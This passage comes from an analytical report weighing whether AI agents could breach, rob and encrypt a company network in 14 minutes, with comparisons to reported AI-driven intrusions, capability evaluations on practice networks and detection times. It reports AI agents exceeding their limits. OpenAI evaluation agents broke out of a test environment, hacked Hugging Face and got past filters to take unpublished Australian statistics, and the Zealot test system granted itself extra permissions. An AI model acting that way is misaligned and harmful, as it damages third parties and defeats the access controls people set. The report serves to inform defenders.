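- seven minutes at an American high school from first access to full control of its Windows network.

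The 26-second figure is the most striking of these but the least informative about AI, because an ordinary script can run a working attack on a known flaw against eleven servers just as quickly. The four-hour figure is more informative because it covers turning two newly disclosed flaws into a usable attack, which a script can't do.

The intruder went from one foothold to control of the whole network in seven minutes, which comes closest to Kennedy's account. PaperCut made this easier because by default it runs with the highest privileges on a Windows machine, and it usually connects to the system that manages an organisation's accounts. An administrator's password would have given Kennedy's attackers a similar advantage.

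Researchers have not reported that the PaperCut attacker encrypted anything. Nevan Beal of Blackpoint told The Hacker News that the methods were consistent with "initial-access activity", meaning break-ins that prepare for a later attack, but that he could not confirm the goal. If the attacker planned to sell the access, encrypting files would have destroyed its value. The campaign therefore doesn't show whether the same agents could have gone on to do what Kennedy described.

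### Thousands of logins in six hours

Google's threat researchers described a financially motivated hacker who used an AI framework to build and run a campaign that stole thousands of logins in under six hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). Kennedy's attackers started with logins of this kind. The article appeared on 17 November, two days before Kennedy's interview.

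The six hours seem to include both the building and the stealing, as the four hours in the PaperCut case include preparation. Kennedy's 14 minutes probably exclude preparation, so they aren't directly comparable with either figure.

### Attacks on online shops

In September, Gambit Security, a security company, reported that AI agents had breached 27 companies and stolen 600,000 credit card records. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* that the agents also installed skimmers on retail sites. A skimmer is code that copies customers' card details as they pay. A thief makes money from it only while nobody notices it, and so has little reason to do anything as conspicuous as encrypting the shop's files.

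The October report about more than 100 companies came from Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. Fagerland found that a Chinese-speaking hacker used the open-source tool Cairn to direct agents against over 1,200 e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. In *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, Harrison Dupré (2026) names the manufacturers John Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins among the companies affected. If the hundred or so companies are the ones the agents breached, the success rate was roughly one in twelve.

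Each successful break-in cost about $50 in AI model fees. The article also gives a time of about 23 hours, but doesn't make clear whether the agents spent that long on each company or on the whole campaign. The second reading would mean a pace of about one site a minute, much faster than 23 hours per company.

The harm at the best-known victims seems to have been modest. Deere said there was no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the site involved held none. Cummins was still investigating a website that an outside supplier ran for it. Breaking into a company's web shop is much less serious than encrypting its file system, but a headline that only counts companies doesn't show which happened.

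Fagerland also saw other criminals using Cairn, one of whom stole credit card data. That resembles Gambit's case, but card theft is too common to conclude that the two reports describe the same case.

### The attacks on South Korean lenders

Another lone attacker, also a Chinese speaker, was in the news that same month for breaking into banks in South Korea. This campaign was separate from the NorForge case. The attacker used a different tool, ARTEX, and a different company, CrowdStrike, investigated. One person could in principle have run both campaigns, but the shared language isn't evidence of that.

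CrowdStrike published its first-hand account, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), on 7 October. The campaign ran from late September to early October. CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one server, which the attacker had left open to the internet, and from there to a second. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, lists what the investigators found on the servers, including written instructions for the AI, configuration files and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

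These records are far better evidence than a victim's logs because they show what the attacker asked the AI to do, which a victim can't normally see. Several of the banks also confirmed that they had lost customers' data, so an agent's output isn't the only evidence of the theft.

Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report, says at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media. The security executive Kaplan (2026), in *NSA official turned founder*, writes that the attacker broke into seven institutions and took the data of about 68,000 people. The first count is probably higher because it includes banks that were targeted but not broken into. Yegaram Savings Bank, with 40,000, and Shinhan Bank, with 25,000, account for most of the people affected, while KB Kookmin Bank accounts for 119.

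ARTEX did most of the searching for weaknesses and breaking in. The attack entered one bank through a service that let brokers check the progress of loans, and another through a system for employees' mobile work. A bank may watch such systems less closely than its main banking application. The human chose the lenders, told the agents how to work, and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

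Kaplan quotes an official at the Korea Financial Security Institute as saying that the AI "did not act autonomously without human involvement", but he thinks the human contribution looks small. Both can be right, because a person can choose a target in a few minutes, and that choice still determines who is harmed. Kaplan has a reason to stress the value of human judgement, since his company, Synack, sells the services of human security testers.

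The division of labour was similar in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Kaplan, Claude Code did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations, while people picked the targets and approved the move from exploring to attacking.

The claim that the attacker in the Korean case is 26 is much less certain than the rest. It comes from a session in which somebody asked Claude to write a security researcher's CV that included an age and a town in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks the details are probably the attacker's own, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that the company can't confirm the link. A man who answered the published phone number told Reuters he knew nothing about it. An attacker would also have good reason to invent such details.

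### What the FBI says about ARTEX

The FBI's warning about ARTEX differs from the other reports because ARTEX is a tool, not a campaign. The FBI issued the alert on 13 November, and the Salina Post, a local news site, reprinted the text as *FBI warning* (2026) on the afternoon of Kennedy's interview.

A Chinese security engineer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents work towards it with little further help. ARTEX doesn't include a language model but can use almost any. DeepSeek was the most common choice on the servers that attackers controlled. It is a cheap Chinese model that seldom refuses when the user presents the work as a security test. The engineer took ARTEX down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

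The FBI says some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. These were presumably the quicker ones. The figure isn't directly comparable with the seven minutes at the high school, which are counted from when the attacker was already inside. It also excludes any time spent stealing data after gaining privileged access.

Several kinds of attacker use ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes spies using it against several high-value targets. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked Chinese state-backed hackers using ARTEX to an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computer systems. The FBI counted attempted sign-ins, which may not have succeeded, at more than 2,250 of the company's customers.

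Amazon found a group that stole keys to AI services and used them to run the AI that searched for more keys. The attacker in the Unit 42 case did something similar with the victim's own AI models. A break-in is already cheap at $50, and an attacker who uses stolen keys doesn't pay even that.

The alert also cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November. Some of these installations must belong to legitimate testers and to people who were just curious.

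On 5 December the FBI followed up with a public notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift". "Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order requires the bureau to use the term. Skinner adds that the FBI named no victims, and that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

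The notice makes Kennedy's general claim, that criminals now attack organisations with AI agents, quite uncontroversial. It describes no victim who could be compared with his client, so it doesn't help with his particular case. Both FBI texts describe the automated part of an attack as running "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", which ends with the theft of data, one step before the encryption in Kennedy's account.

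ARTEX is one example of what "over 30 different types of agents" might look like, because its agents have specialised jobs. But nothing public connects the tool with Kennedy's client, and other frameworks also divide work among specialised agents.

### When nobody ordered the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the incident Kennedy had explained on CNBC. No criminal was behind the attack, but an investigator who saw only the victim's side of such a case could easily have looked for one.

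A similar attack had hit a website of Australia's health statistics agency in June. According to *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which agents had to answer questions about Australia. When the agents couldn't find the answers in public sources, they looked for private data. Cloudflare, a web security company, blocked two of their attempts. They then got past the filters on a server that developers used for testing and downloaded unpublished statistics, but no patient data.

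A criminal operator is still by far the most likely explanation for the attack on Kennedy's client. An agent trying to answer a question would have no use for ransomware, and someone had to supply the passwords. But Kennedy has not mentioned a ransom demand, which would be the simplest sign that a person was waiting to be paid.

### The cases side by side

The table includes JADEPUFFER and the Unit 42 ransomware case for comparison. Cells in Kennedy's row are empty where he has given no details publicly.

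| Case | Reported by | Evidence | Victims | Time | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut servers | GreyNoise, Blackpoint | Decoy systems, two independent reports | 395 identified organisations | Under 4 hours to first victim; 7 minutes to full control of one school | Developed the attack and broke into servers | Tried to spare 28 countries |
| Login theft | Google | Google's own research | Thousands of logins | Under 6 hours | Built and ran the operation | Very little |
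| Card theft | Gambit Security | Gambit's own research | 27 companies | – | Broke in, stole card records, installed skimmers | – |
| Online shops | NorForge | Fagerland's research on Cairn users | Over 100 companies | About 23 hours, basis unclear | Attacked over 1,200 sites | One hacker directed the agents |
| Korean lenders | CrowdStrike | The attacker's exposed files | 7 institutions, about 68,000 people | Late September to early October | Found weaknesses and broke in | Chose targets, gave instructions, looked for buyers |
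| ARTEX intrusions | FBI | Investigations and victims' reports | No total | Under 3 hours to privileged access in some | Most steps up to data theft | Set the goals |
| Australian health statistics | OpenAI, Transluce (an AI safety non-profit) | OpenAI's statement, outside research | 1 agency | – | Looked for a way in and took unpublished statistics | Set a test, ordered no attack |
| JADEPUFFER | Sysdig | Captured code, planted text | 1 in the first attack | 31 seconds for one correction | Broke in and encrypted 1,342 records | Chose the victim, provided servers |
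| Ransomware case | Unit 42 | Agents' notes, calls to models, attacker's statement | 1 company | Under 10 hours | Mapped the network, searched for passwords | Set objectives, made the main decisions |
| Kennedy's account | David Kennedy | | 1 company | 14 minutes | Probed systems, got past the second login check, took data, encrypted files | |

### Which parts of Kennedy's account have precedents

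Most parts of the attack Kennedy described have parallels in other cases. The JADEPUFFER intruder logged in with valid credentials, and the attacker in the Unit 42 case stole keys and used them. Nearly all the criminal cases involved data theft, although in JADEPUFFER the only sign of it was the agent's own claim. The flaw in the two-factor check roughly resembles one that Google reported in May, which criminals had found using an AI model.

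Other attacks have also used agents in parallel, though mostly against many victims. Hundreds of agents took part in the PaperCut campaign, but they were spread across 395 organisations. Documented cases of several agents attacking one target involve smaller numbers. In Taiwan in July, up to eight sub-agents attacked in twelve waves over four days, according to Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks*, which summarises research by the security company Dream. More than 30 types at once against a single company would be far more than that.

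Encryption is the rarest part. Of the cases in the table, only JADEPUFFER and the Unit 42 case were ransomware attacks. JADEPUFFER encrypted configuration records on one database server, which is much less than "the entire file system", however that phrase is interpreted.

If Kennedy's account is accurate in every detail, it describes something new, because none of these cases combines all the parts of that attack within minutes. The Unit 42 case comes closest in content, with several agents, stolen keys and ransomware on one company's network, but it took up to ten hours, compared with 14 minutes in Kennedy's account. The high school break-in was faster than the attack Kennedy describes, but no one has reported that it went beyond control of the network.

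This is a weaker reason for doubt than it may seem, because of how such cases become public. CrowdStrike could describe the Korean campaign in detail because the attacker left files publicly accessible. GreyNoise had been tracking the network address behind the PaperCut campaign since early July, because attacks on several other makers' internet-facing products had come from it. A careful attacker who goes after one company leaves neither exposed files nor an address known from other attacks. The victim, its lawyers and the firm it hires may be the only people who learn what happened, and they usually don't want to publish it.

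Published cases also make agents look more reliable than they are, because failed attacks rarely make the news. One exception is the DeepSeek and Hermes Agent campaign that Unit 42 reconstructed. The agent selected and attacked about 460 targets on its own and mostly failed, according to Softprom. The confirmed results were data theft from three devices and the ability to run commands on eleven other systems.

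Given those failure rates, the plausibility of Kennedy's account depends heavily on how many companies the attackers tried. An attack in which every step worked within 14 minutes would be very surprising as a first attempt, but much easier to believe as the best of several hundred. Kennedy has described one victim and has not said whether the same agents targeted anyone else.

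## Whether AI agents could do this in 14 minutes

Kennedy's 14 minutes could describe a fast but fairly ordinary attack or something nobody has documented before, depending largely on when the count starts and stops.

### What the clock measures

The 14 minutes could begin at the agents' first probe, at the successful login, or when they got past the second check. They could end when the ransomware started or when it had encrypted the last file. The shortest of these periods leaves out all the searching and nearly all the encryption.

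The published summaries weakly support the longest reading. Bureau of AI lists the steps from the probing to the encryption and says they all happened within 14 minutes. In the summary at the top of the International Business Times UK article, the attack bypasses two-factor authentication, steals data and encrypts the file system in that time, with no mention of the probing. Bureau of AI relied on that article, so the difference may come from how somebody condensed a list rather than from anything Kennedy said.

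The count may also not start at the true first probe, because investigators usually work backwards from the damage and can only start the clock at the earliest trace they can connect to the intruder. Even an empty web server is likely to receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay by Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. A few careful probes from the previous week would be hard to find among those. Kennedy's team had been on the case for less than a day, so it could easily have mistaken the start of the final burst for the start of the operation.

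The end is easier to establish, because an encrypted file normally shows when it was last changed. But encryption can finish many minutes after the ransomware starts, and Kennedy's account mentions both events.

### How fast intruders moved in 2025

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time from the first foothold in a network to reaching a second machine or gaining higher privileges. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*. CrowdStrike calls the latest change a 65% increase in speed, which is equivalent to a drop of about 40% in breakout time.

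CrowdStrike also mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access. This was probably a separate attack from the 27-second breakout. Hutchins treats them as the same case, which is an easy mistake because the two numbers usually appear together. But CrowdStrike attributes the theft to "one intrusion" without connecting it to the breakout, and it-daily's *CrowdStrike: Attackers breach networks in under 30 minutes* places it "in another case".

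Breakout time covers only part of the attack Kennedy described. It is measured from the moment the intruder gets in, so it leaves out the search for a flaw, and it ends before the intruder has necessarily found the valuable data, copied it or encrypted anything. Someone who breaks out in 27 seconds may spend the next two days looking for the right server. An attacker who logs in with an administrator's account, though, may hardly need to break out. The average also leaves out every intruder who never got past the first machine.

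In the incidents handled in 2025 by Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team behind the ten-hour case, the time from first access to data theft fell to as little as 72 minutes, about four times as fast as the year before, according to the network security company Aviatrix. This doesn't fit easily with CrowdStrike's four minutes, but the two firms have different clients and may be counting to different points, such as the start or the end of the theft. By both figures, 14 minutes for theft and encryption together looks very fast for 2025, though CrowdStrike's case makes it look less extreme.

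CrowdStrike doesn't claim that AI was involved in either of its two fast cases. If theft can begin in the fourth minute, ten minutes remain for copying and encrypting. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much data there is.

### How much data fits into 14 minutes

A steady 1 gigabit per second connection can move at most 105 gigabytes in 14 minutes, and a 100 megabit per second connection can move at most 10.5 gigabytes. The agents would have had less than 14 minutes to copy data if they also had to break in and encrypt files. If copying took a third of the time, the limits would be 35 gigabytes on the faster connection and 3.5 gigabytes on the slower one.

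Even 3.5 gigabytes is a lot of text. If a customer record takes up 2 kilobytes, that is enough for 1.75 million customers. The agents could therefore have taken a "substantial amount of data" in under five minutes, provided they knew what to take. At most companies they could not have taken everything, because a single terabyte needs two hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. (If the data was in a cloud service, the agents might have copied it inside the provider's network, in which case the company's own connection would not have limited them.)

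Storage speed limits encryption more than the internet connection does, because the ransomware reads each file and writes it back in the same place. At an assumed speed of 500 megabytes per second, ransomware on one server would encrypt 140 gigabytes in 280 seconds and 420 gigabytes in 14 minutes. Many ransomware programs encrypt only part of each file, which still makes most files unusable and lets the program get through far more of them.

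A hundred computers can encrypt their own disks in about the same time as one if the attacker can start the ransomware on all of them at once, which usually requires administrator control over the whole network. A single very large shared store can take longer to encrypt because all the files pass through the same hardware.

The account therefore fits an attack on a small or medium-sized company, or on one important application at a larger company, along with its database and shared files. It could also fit a large company if the ransomware reached all its machines at once, but the attackers would then have needed control of the whole network within minutes. It doesn't fit well with a company that had tens of terabytes in one store fully encrypted, but Kennedy didn't describe anything like that.

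AI makes almost no difference to these numbers, because ordinary programs do the copying and encrypting, and they run at the same speed whether a person or an AI starts them. Agents could save time deciding what to do next.

### How many decisions fit

Language models are slow compared with ordinary software. In one published case, the JADEPUFFER intruder took 31 seconds to diagnose and correct a failed login. If every decision in Kennedy's case took that long, the agents had time for 27 in a row in 14 minutes. If copying and encrypting each took a third of that time, nine decisions were left for everything else. Nine could be enough if the agents started with a good account on a simple network and made few mistakes.

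Working in parallel helps with some of this. Thirty agents can each try a different way around a login, so a search that would take one agent an hour could take two minutes if the work divides evenly. But steps that depend on each other have to happen in order. An agent has to get in before any agent can find a database, and the database has to be found before it can be copied. In Kennedy's account many agents probed the systems at once, and probing is the part of an attack where using more agents saves the most time, which is a small point in the account's favour.

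Hutchins puts the speed of leading models at 30 to 400 tokens per second, a token being a word or a piece of one. At those rates, thirty agents would write between about 760,000 and 10 million tokens in 14 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on a practice network. The comparison is rough, because a model uses many of those tokens for reading, which is faster than writing. But it suggests that a 14-minute attack would need an easier target than the institute's, a model that uses fewer tokens, or many more than thirty agents.

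In AISI's tests, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering problem, which required working out what a program does without its original code. According to Digital Today, a human expert might have needed about 12 hours, which would make the model about 70 times as fast. At that ratio, a model would get through a network that takes an expert 20 hours in 17 minutes, which is close to Kennedy's 14 minutes.

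That closeness is partly luck. The reverse-engineering problem was a self-contained puzzle, whereas an intruder in a real network has to wait for scans to finish and servers to respond. The puzzle also presumably suited the model. Still, the ratio shows that a time can be plausible for an AI agent even if it would be absurd for a human expert.

### What AI agents achieve on practice networks

A practice network is a simulated company network that testers build so that people or AI can attack it safely. AISI's best-known one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has access to the network from the start, so the test begins roughly where Kennedy's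 attackers would have been after logging in, and it ends before any ransomware.

AISI reported the first complete solution in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the same Anthropic model did better a month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and also solved Cooling Tower, a second network built around industrial control systems. In the summer, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a Chinese model and described the work in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI published the newest results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

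| Published in 2026 | Model | Practice network | Complete solutions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | 16 of 32 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
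| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | – |

The 3 in 10 result from April is badly out of date, though it still circulates as the measure of what AI can do to a company network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The two newest models found their own way through without human help. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) is a fair headline for those two models, though GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the new networks, responded by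 urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

These results make it plausible that AI agents can get through a company network unaided, but they are much weaker evidence that agents can do it in 14 minutes. AISI's April and May reports and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 measure success in steps and tokens and give no run times, so a model that took a day would score the same as one that took 15 minutes.

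AISI publishes a measure called a time horizon. It is the length of task, in human expert hours, that a model can complete with a given reliability, and it doesn't measure how fast the model works. A model with a 12-hour horizon can do work that takes an expert 12 hours, but it may finish in ten minutes, as GPT-5.5 did, or take much longer. In February the institute estimated that the time horizon for security tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above that trend.

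#### Missing defenders

The Last Ones has no active defenders or security software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI rightly warned in April that its result might not carry over to well-defended systems. This matters less in Kennedy's case because, by his account, nobody at the company reacted for about four and a half hours, so the client effectively had no active defenders during the 14 minutes. Software may still have blocked some of the agents' attempts automatically.

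The security testing firm Irregular had examined one of the models that later solved Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's December result, because a network with stronger controls can still fall short of "fully hardened", and each organisation built its own targets.

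The model also succeeded in only 52% of Irregular's evasion tests, barely better than its predecessor's 51%. But an attacker who finishes in 14 minutes has less need to evade detection, because setting off an alarm hardly matters if nobody is likely to look at it for an hour.

#### Models that criminals can use

AISI tested the two Astra models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. A criminal would have to get around those safeguards or use a model without effective ones, which makes Kimi K3 more relevant. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own machines. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks in the tests.

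Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models that UK AISI and CAISI compared it with solved it in six and seven. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, reached only step 11 on average. A one-in-ten success rate is poor for attacking one chosen company, but good enough for a gang that tries hundreds. The test dates from July, and a criminal in November may have had something better.

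### The Zealot test

An experiment by Unit 42 comes closest to providing a published time for a complete attack by AI agents. Its researchers built Zealot, a system in which a supervising agent directs three specialist agents for networks, applications and cloud services. They put it in an isolated cloud environment and told it in a few sentences to steal sensitive data from a database. Zealot did so without step-by-step instructions, and when it discovered that it lacked permission to access the data, it gave itself more permissions.

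The staged attack took two to three minutes to get from first access to the stolen data, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, a summary on a site that collects articles for programmers. Unit 42's own report gives no run time, so readers can't tell from it whether that was typical or the fastest of many runs.

The report does suggest that the time varied a great deal. The network agent sometimes examined an address at length before giving up, even though a human observer could see at once that it was irrelevant. In several cases the agents got stuck in loops until a person stepped in. Runs like these would presumably have taken much longer than three minutes.

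Unit 42 had also planted the weaknesses that Zealot exploited. The agents began on a machine inside the cloud environment, had no second login check to get past and encrypted nothing. Kennedy's agents would have had a harder job in all these respects. But Zealot's specialists took turns, with the supervisor choosing the next one after each result, whereas Kennedy described many agents working at the same time. Zealot took three minutes to do an easier job one step at a time, so 14 minutes seems reasonable for a harder job done in parallel, if the reported time is right.

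Complete attacks on real organisations have taken longer. Unit 42's ransomware case lasted just under ten hours. In October, AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The seven-minute takeover of the American high school's network remains the best evidence of speed outside a test.

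### Hutchins's case against "machine speed"

Hutchins accepts that attackers are getting faster, but he disputes that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, has much to do with it. He thinks security companies promote the idea to sell AI defences.

He first argues that three older worms were faster than any AI agent on record, though none of them used a language model. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. WannaCry spread through networks in 2017 without anyone steering it.

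He writes that AI models are among the slowest forms of automation, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT needs to answer "hello". Ransomware gangs do still work mostly by hand between gaining a first foothold and taking control of the network. But he thinks the routes through most networks are so similar that a simple script could cover them. He says criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough.

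Hutchins also argues against CrowdStrike using its own figures, which show that breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and have kept falling at what he calls a steady rate. CrowdStrike says that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89% in a year. Attackers could become more active without becoming faster, so, as Hutchins points out, this increase doesn't establish that AI caused the shorter breakout times.

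MalwareTech's last argument is about cost and reliability. Mythos Preview failed in seven of ten attempts on a network with no real defences. Each attempt cost up to $12,500, and he calculates that each success would cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a gang to hire several people.

### How the argument holds up

The argument about cost is the most outdated. The essay appeared in September, and the attacker in the NorForge case spent about $50 in model fees on each successful break-in. Getting into a web shop is easier than taking over a whole network, but that doesn't explain all of such a large difference in cost. The failure rate was already out of date when Hutchins used it, because in May AISI had reported a rate of 6 in 10 for a newer version of the same model. Zero Energy has since weakened the point further.

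Hutchins also wrote that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare. Since then, security firms have described hundreds of organisations that lost control of a server or a website to AI agents, and the FBI has warned about them twice. "Extremely rare" no longer seems right for break-ins and data theft. It is more accurate for ransomware, which Hutchins chose to concentrate on, as JADEPUFFER and the Unit 42 case are the only documented examples.

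CrowdStrike (2026) took the opposite view in August and described AI as "embedded across modern adversary operations". In one of its leading examples, hackers linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a working demonstration being published. That is fast, but it is the time from publication to attack, not the speed of an attack inside a network. In another example, AI was the target, as hackers linked to North Korea tampered with 131 software packages for AI developers.

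The figures on breakout time support Hutchins less than he suggests. The average fell by about 21% a year between 2021 and 2024, then by 40% in 2025. The decline looks steadier in minutes, at about 17 a year and then 19, but percentages are the better guide because a time that is already down to 29 minutes can't keep falling by 17 a year. Something may have changed in 2025, such as the use of AI, more stolen administrator accounts or a different mix of clients, but one year of data isn't enough to tell which.

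Later figures may not settle the question either. CrowdStrike's August report, a separate annual publication, used to count only intrusions in which a person was at the keyboard. It now includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). This probably gives a more accurate picture of current attacks. But if CrowdStrike also started including automated attacks in its breakout times, the average could drop sharply even if no attacker had become faster.

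Hutchins is right that language models are slow, and the 2026 cases don't change that. But their slowness matters less than he suggests, because an agent can write a program once and let the program run at full speed. The PaperCut campaign seems to have worked roughly like this, although *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (Abdullahi, 2026) credits the agents themselves with the speed.

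An agent should therefore be compared with the person it replaces. Hutchins identifies the stretch from foothold to full control as the part that people still do by hand, and people read slowly, make typing errors and take breaks. An agent that needs half a minute for each decision is far slower than WannaCry but still much faster than a person. WannaCry could also do only what its developers had built into it, which would not have included the login logic of one particular company's application.

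Whether the attack could have taken 14 minutes and whether AI carried it out are partly separate questions. If Kennedy counted from a login with an administrator's account to the start of the ransomware, and the attackers already knew about the flaw in the two-factor check, a well-prepared gang with good scripts could have done it in 14 minutes without AI. If he counted from the first probe of an unfamiliar application to the last encrypted file, a script could not have done it, because a person or an AI had to find the flaw along the way. The best models of late 2026 could plausibly do that against a small network, but nobody has published a test or a case in which AI agents did all of it in anything close to 14 minutes.

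## Why the attack went unnoticed for four and a half hours

Kennedy says the client's staff learned of the attack from errors, restarts and finally an outage, about four and a half hours late. The agents had finished more than four hours earlier. The delay was short compared with the days most companies take to notice an intruder, and even a team that had noticed at once would have had very little time to act.

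### From alert to containment

Security software raises an alert when activity on a computer or an account matches a suspicious pattern. At larger companies, the alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts employed by the company or by a firm it hires. An alert often doesn't stop an attack by itself. Hutchins writes in his essay on MalwareTech that an analyst has to check that the alert is real and raise an incident, other people have to review it and decide what to do, and somebody then has to remove the intruder and close the ways back in. He says this can take days.

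Sometimes the security software raises no alert. Many companies run their security products with only the default rules, according to Hutchins, and an intruder with a real user's password gives the software little to detect. When ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, asked organisations what had delayed a critical alert, 38% said the attackers' activity had looked like legitimate work, and 34% said the attackers had used valid accounts with high privileges. Companies that switch on every available rule instead overwhelm their analysts with false alarms. In the same survey, 30% blamed alert fatigue.

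Hutchins thinks the most common failure comes later, when the software has raised the right alert but the company doesn't react in time. In many companies the SOC doesn't directly control the repair work, so it has to wait for other departments, and the ransomware often starts running during that wait. He gives no figures for this, but *Nowhere, man* (2026), Sophos' annual analysis of the attacks its staff handled, describes a case of slow response. An attacker tricked employees into giving up their logins, and the company was slow to reset them. Nearly a week later the attacker still had access and sent a third wave of fake emails from another employee's real account. By the time Sophos' team stopped the attack, it had affected more than a fifth of the employees in some way.

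Nobody has said why Kennedy's client took so long to notice the attack. The software may have missed it, or it may have raised an alert that nobody was awake to read. A company needs better detection in the first case and mostly needs somebody on call in the second.

### How long other companies take

Security reports usually call detection time "dwell time", which Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) defines as the time from the start of malicious activity to its detection by defenders. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, whose *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the attacks it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Long espionage operations and North Koreans who got themselves hired as IT workers account for much of the increase.

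| Cases | Source | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|
| All investigations | Mandiant | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage | Mandiant | 122 days (median) |
| All cases | Sophos | 3 days (median) |
| Incident response clients, all attacks | Sophos | 5 days (median) |
| Incident response clients, without ransomware | Sophos | 6 days (median) |
| Customers Sophos monitors | Sophos | 2 days (median) |
| Ransomware victims | ExtraHop | Nearly 2.5 weeks (average) |
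| Kennedy's client | David Kennedy | About 4.5 hours |

Ransomware victims usually find out sooner than victims of spying, because ransomware attackers want to be noticed once the files are encrypted. Sophos' report gives no separate median for ransomware, but among its incident response clients it can't be more than five days, since the median for all of those clients is five. ExtraHop's figure is much longer, perhaps partly because it is an average, which a few very long intrusions can raise.

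The client's four and a half hours was fast compared with Sophos' three days. The security company Huntress found that ransomware gangs take much longer too, an average of 20 hours from entry to ransom. It says this is up from 17 because the gangs now spend longer looking for valuable data.

The comparison makes the client's detection look better than it was, though. In an ordinary ransomware case, most of the detection time passes before the encryption, while the intruder explores the network and avoids attention. Kennedy's client noticed only the damage, after four and a half hours, and might well have missed a patient intruder for weeks.

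Detection times are better compared from the moment of the theft. In Sophos' cases, attackers copied data about 79 hours after they got in, and the victims detected the attack 1.9 hours later. Kennedy's client took more than four hours after the theft to detect its attack, over twice as long, even though its files were already encrypted for most of that time.

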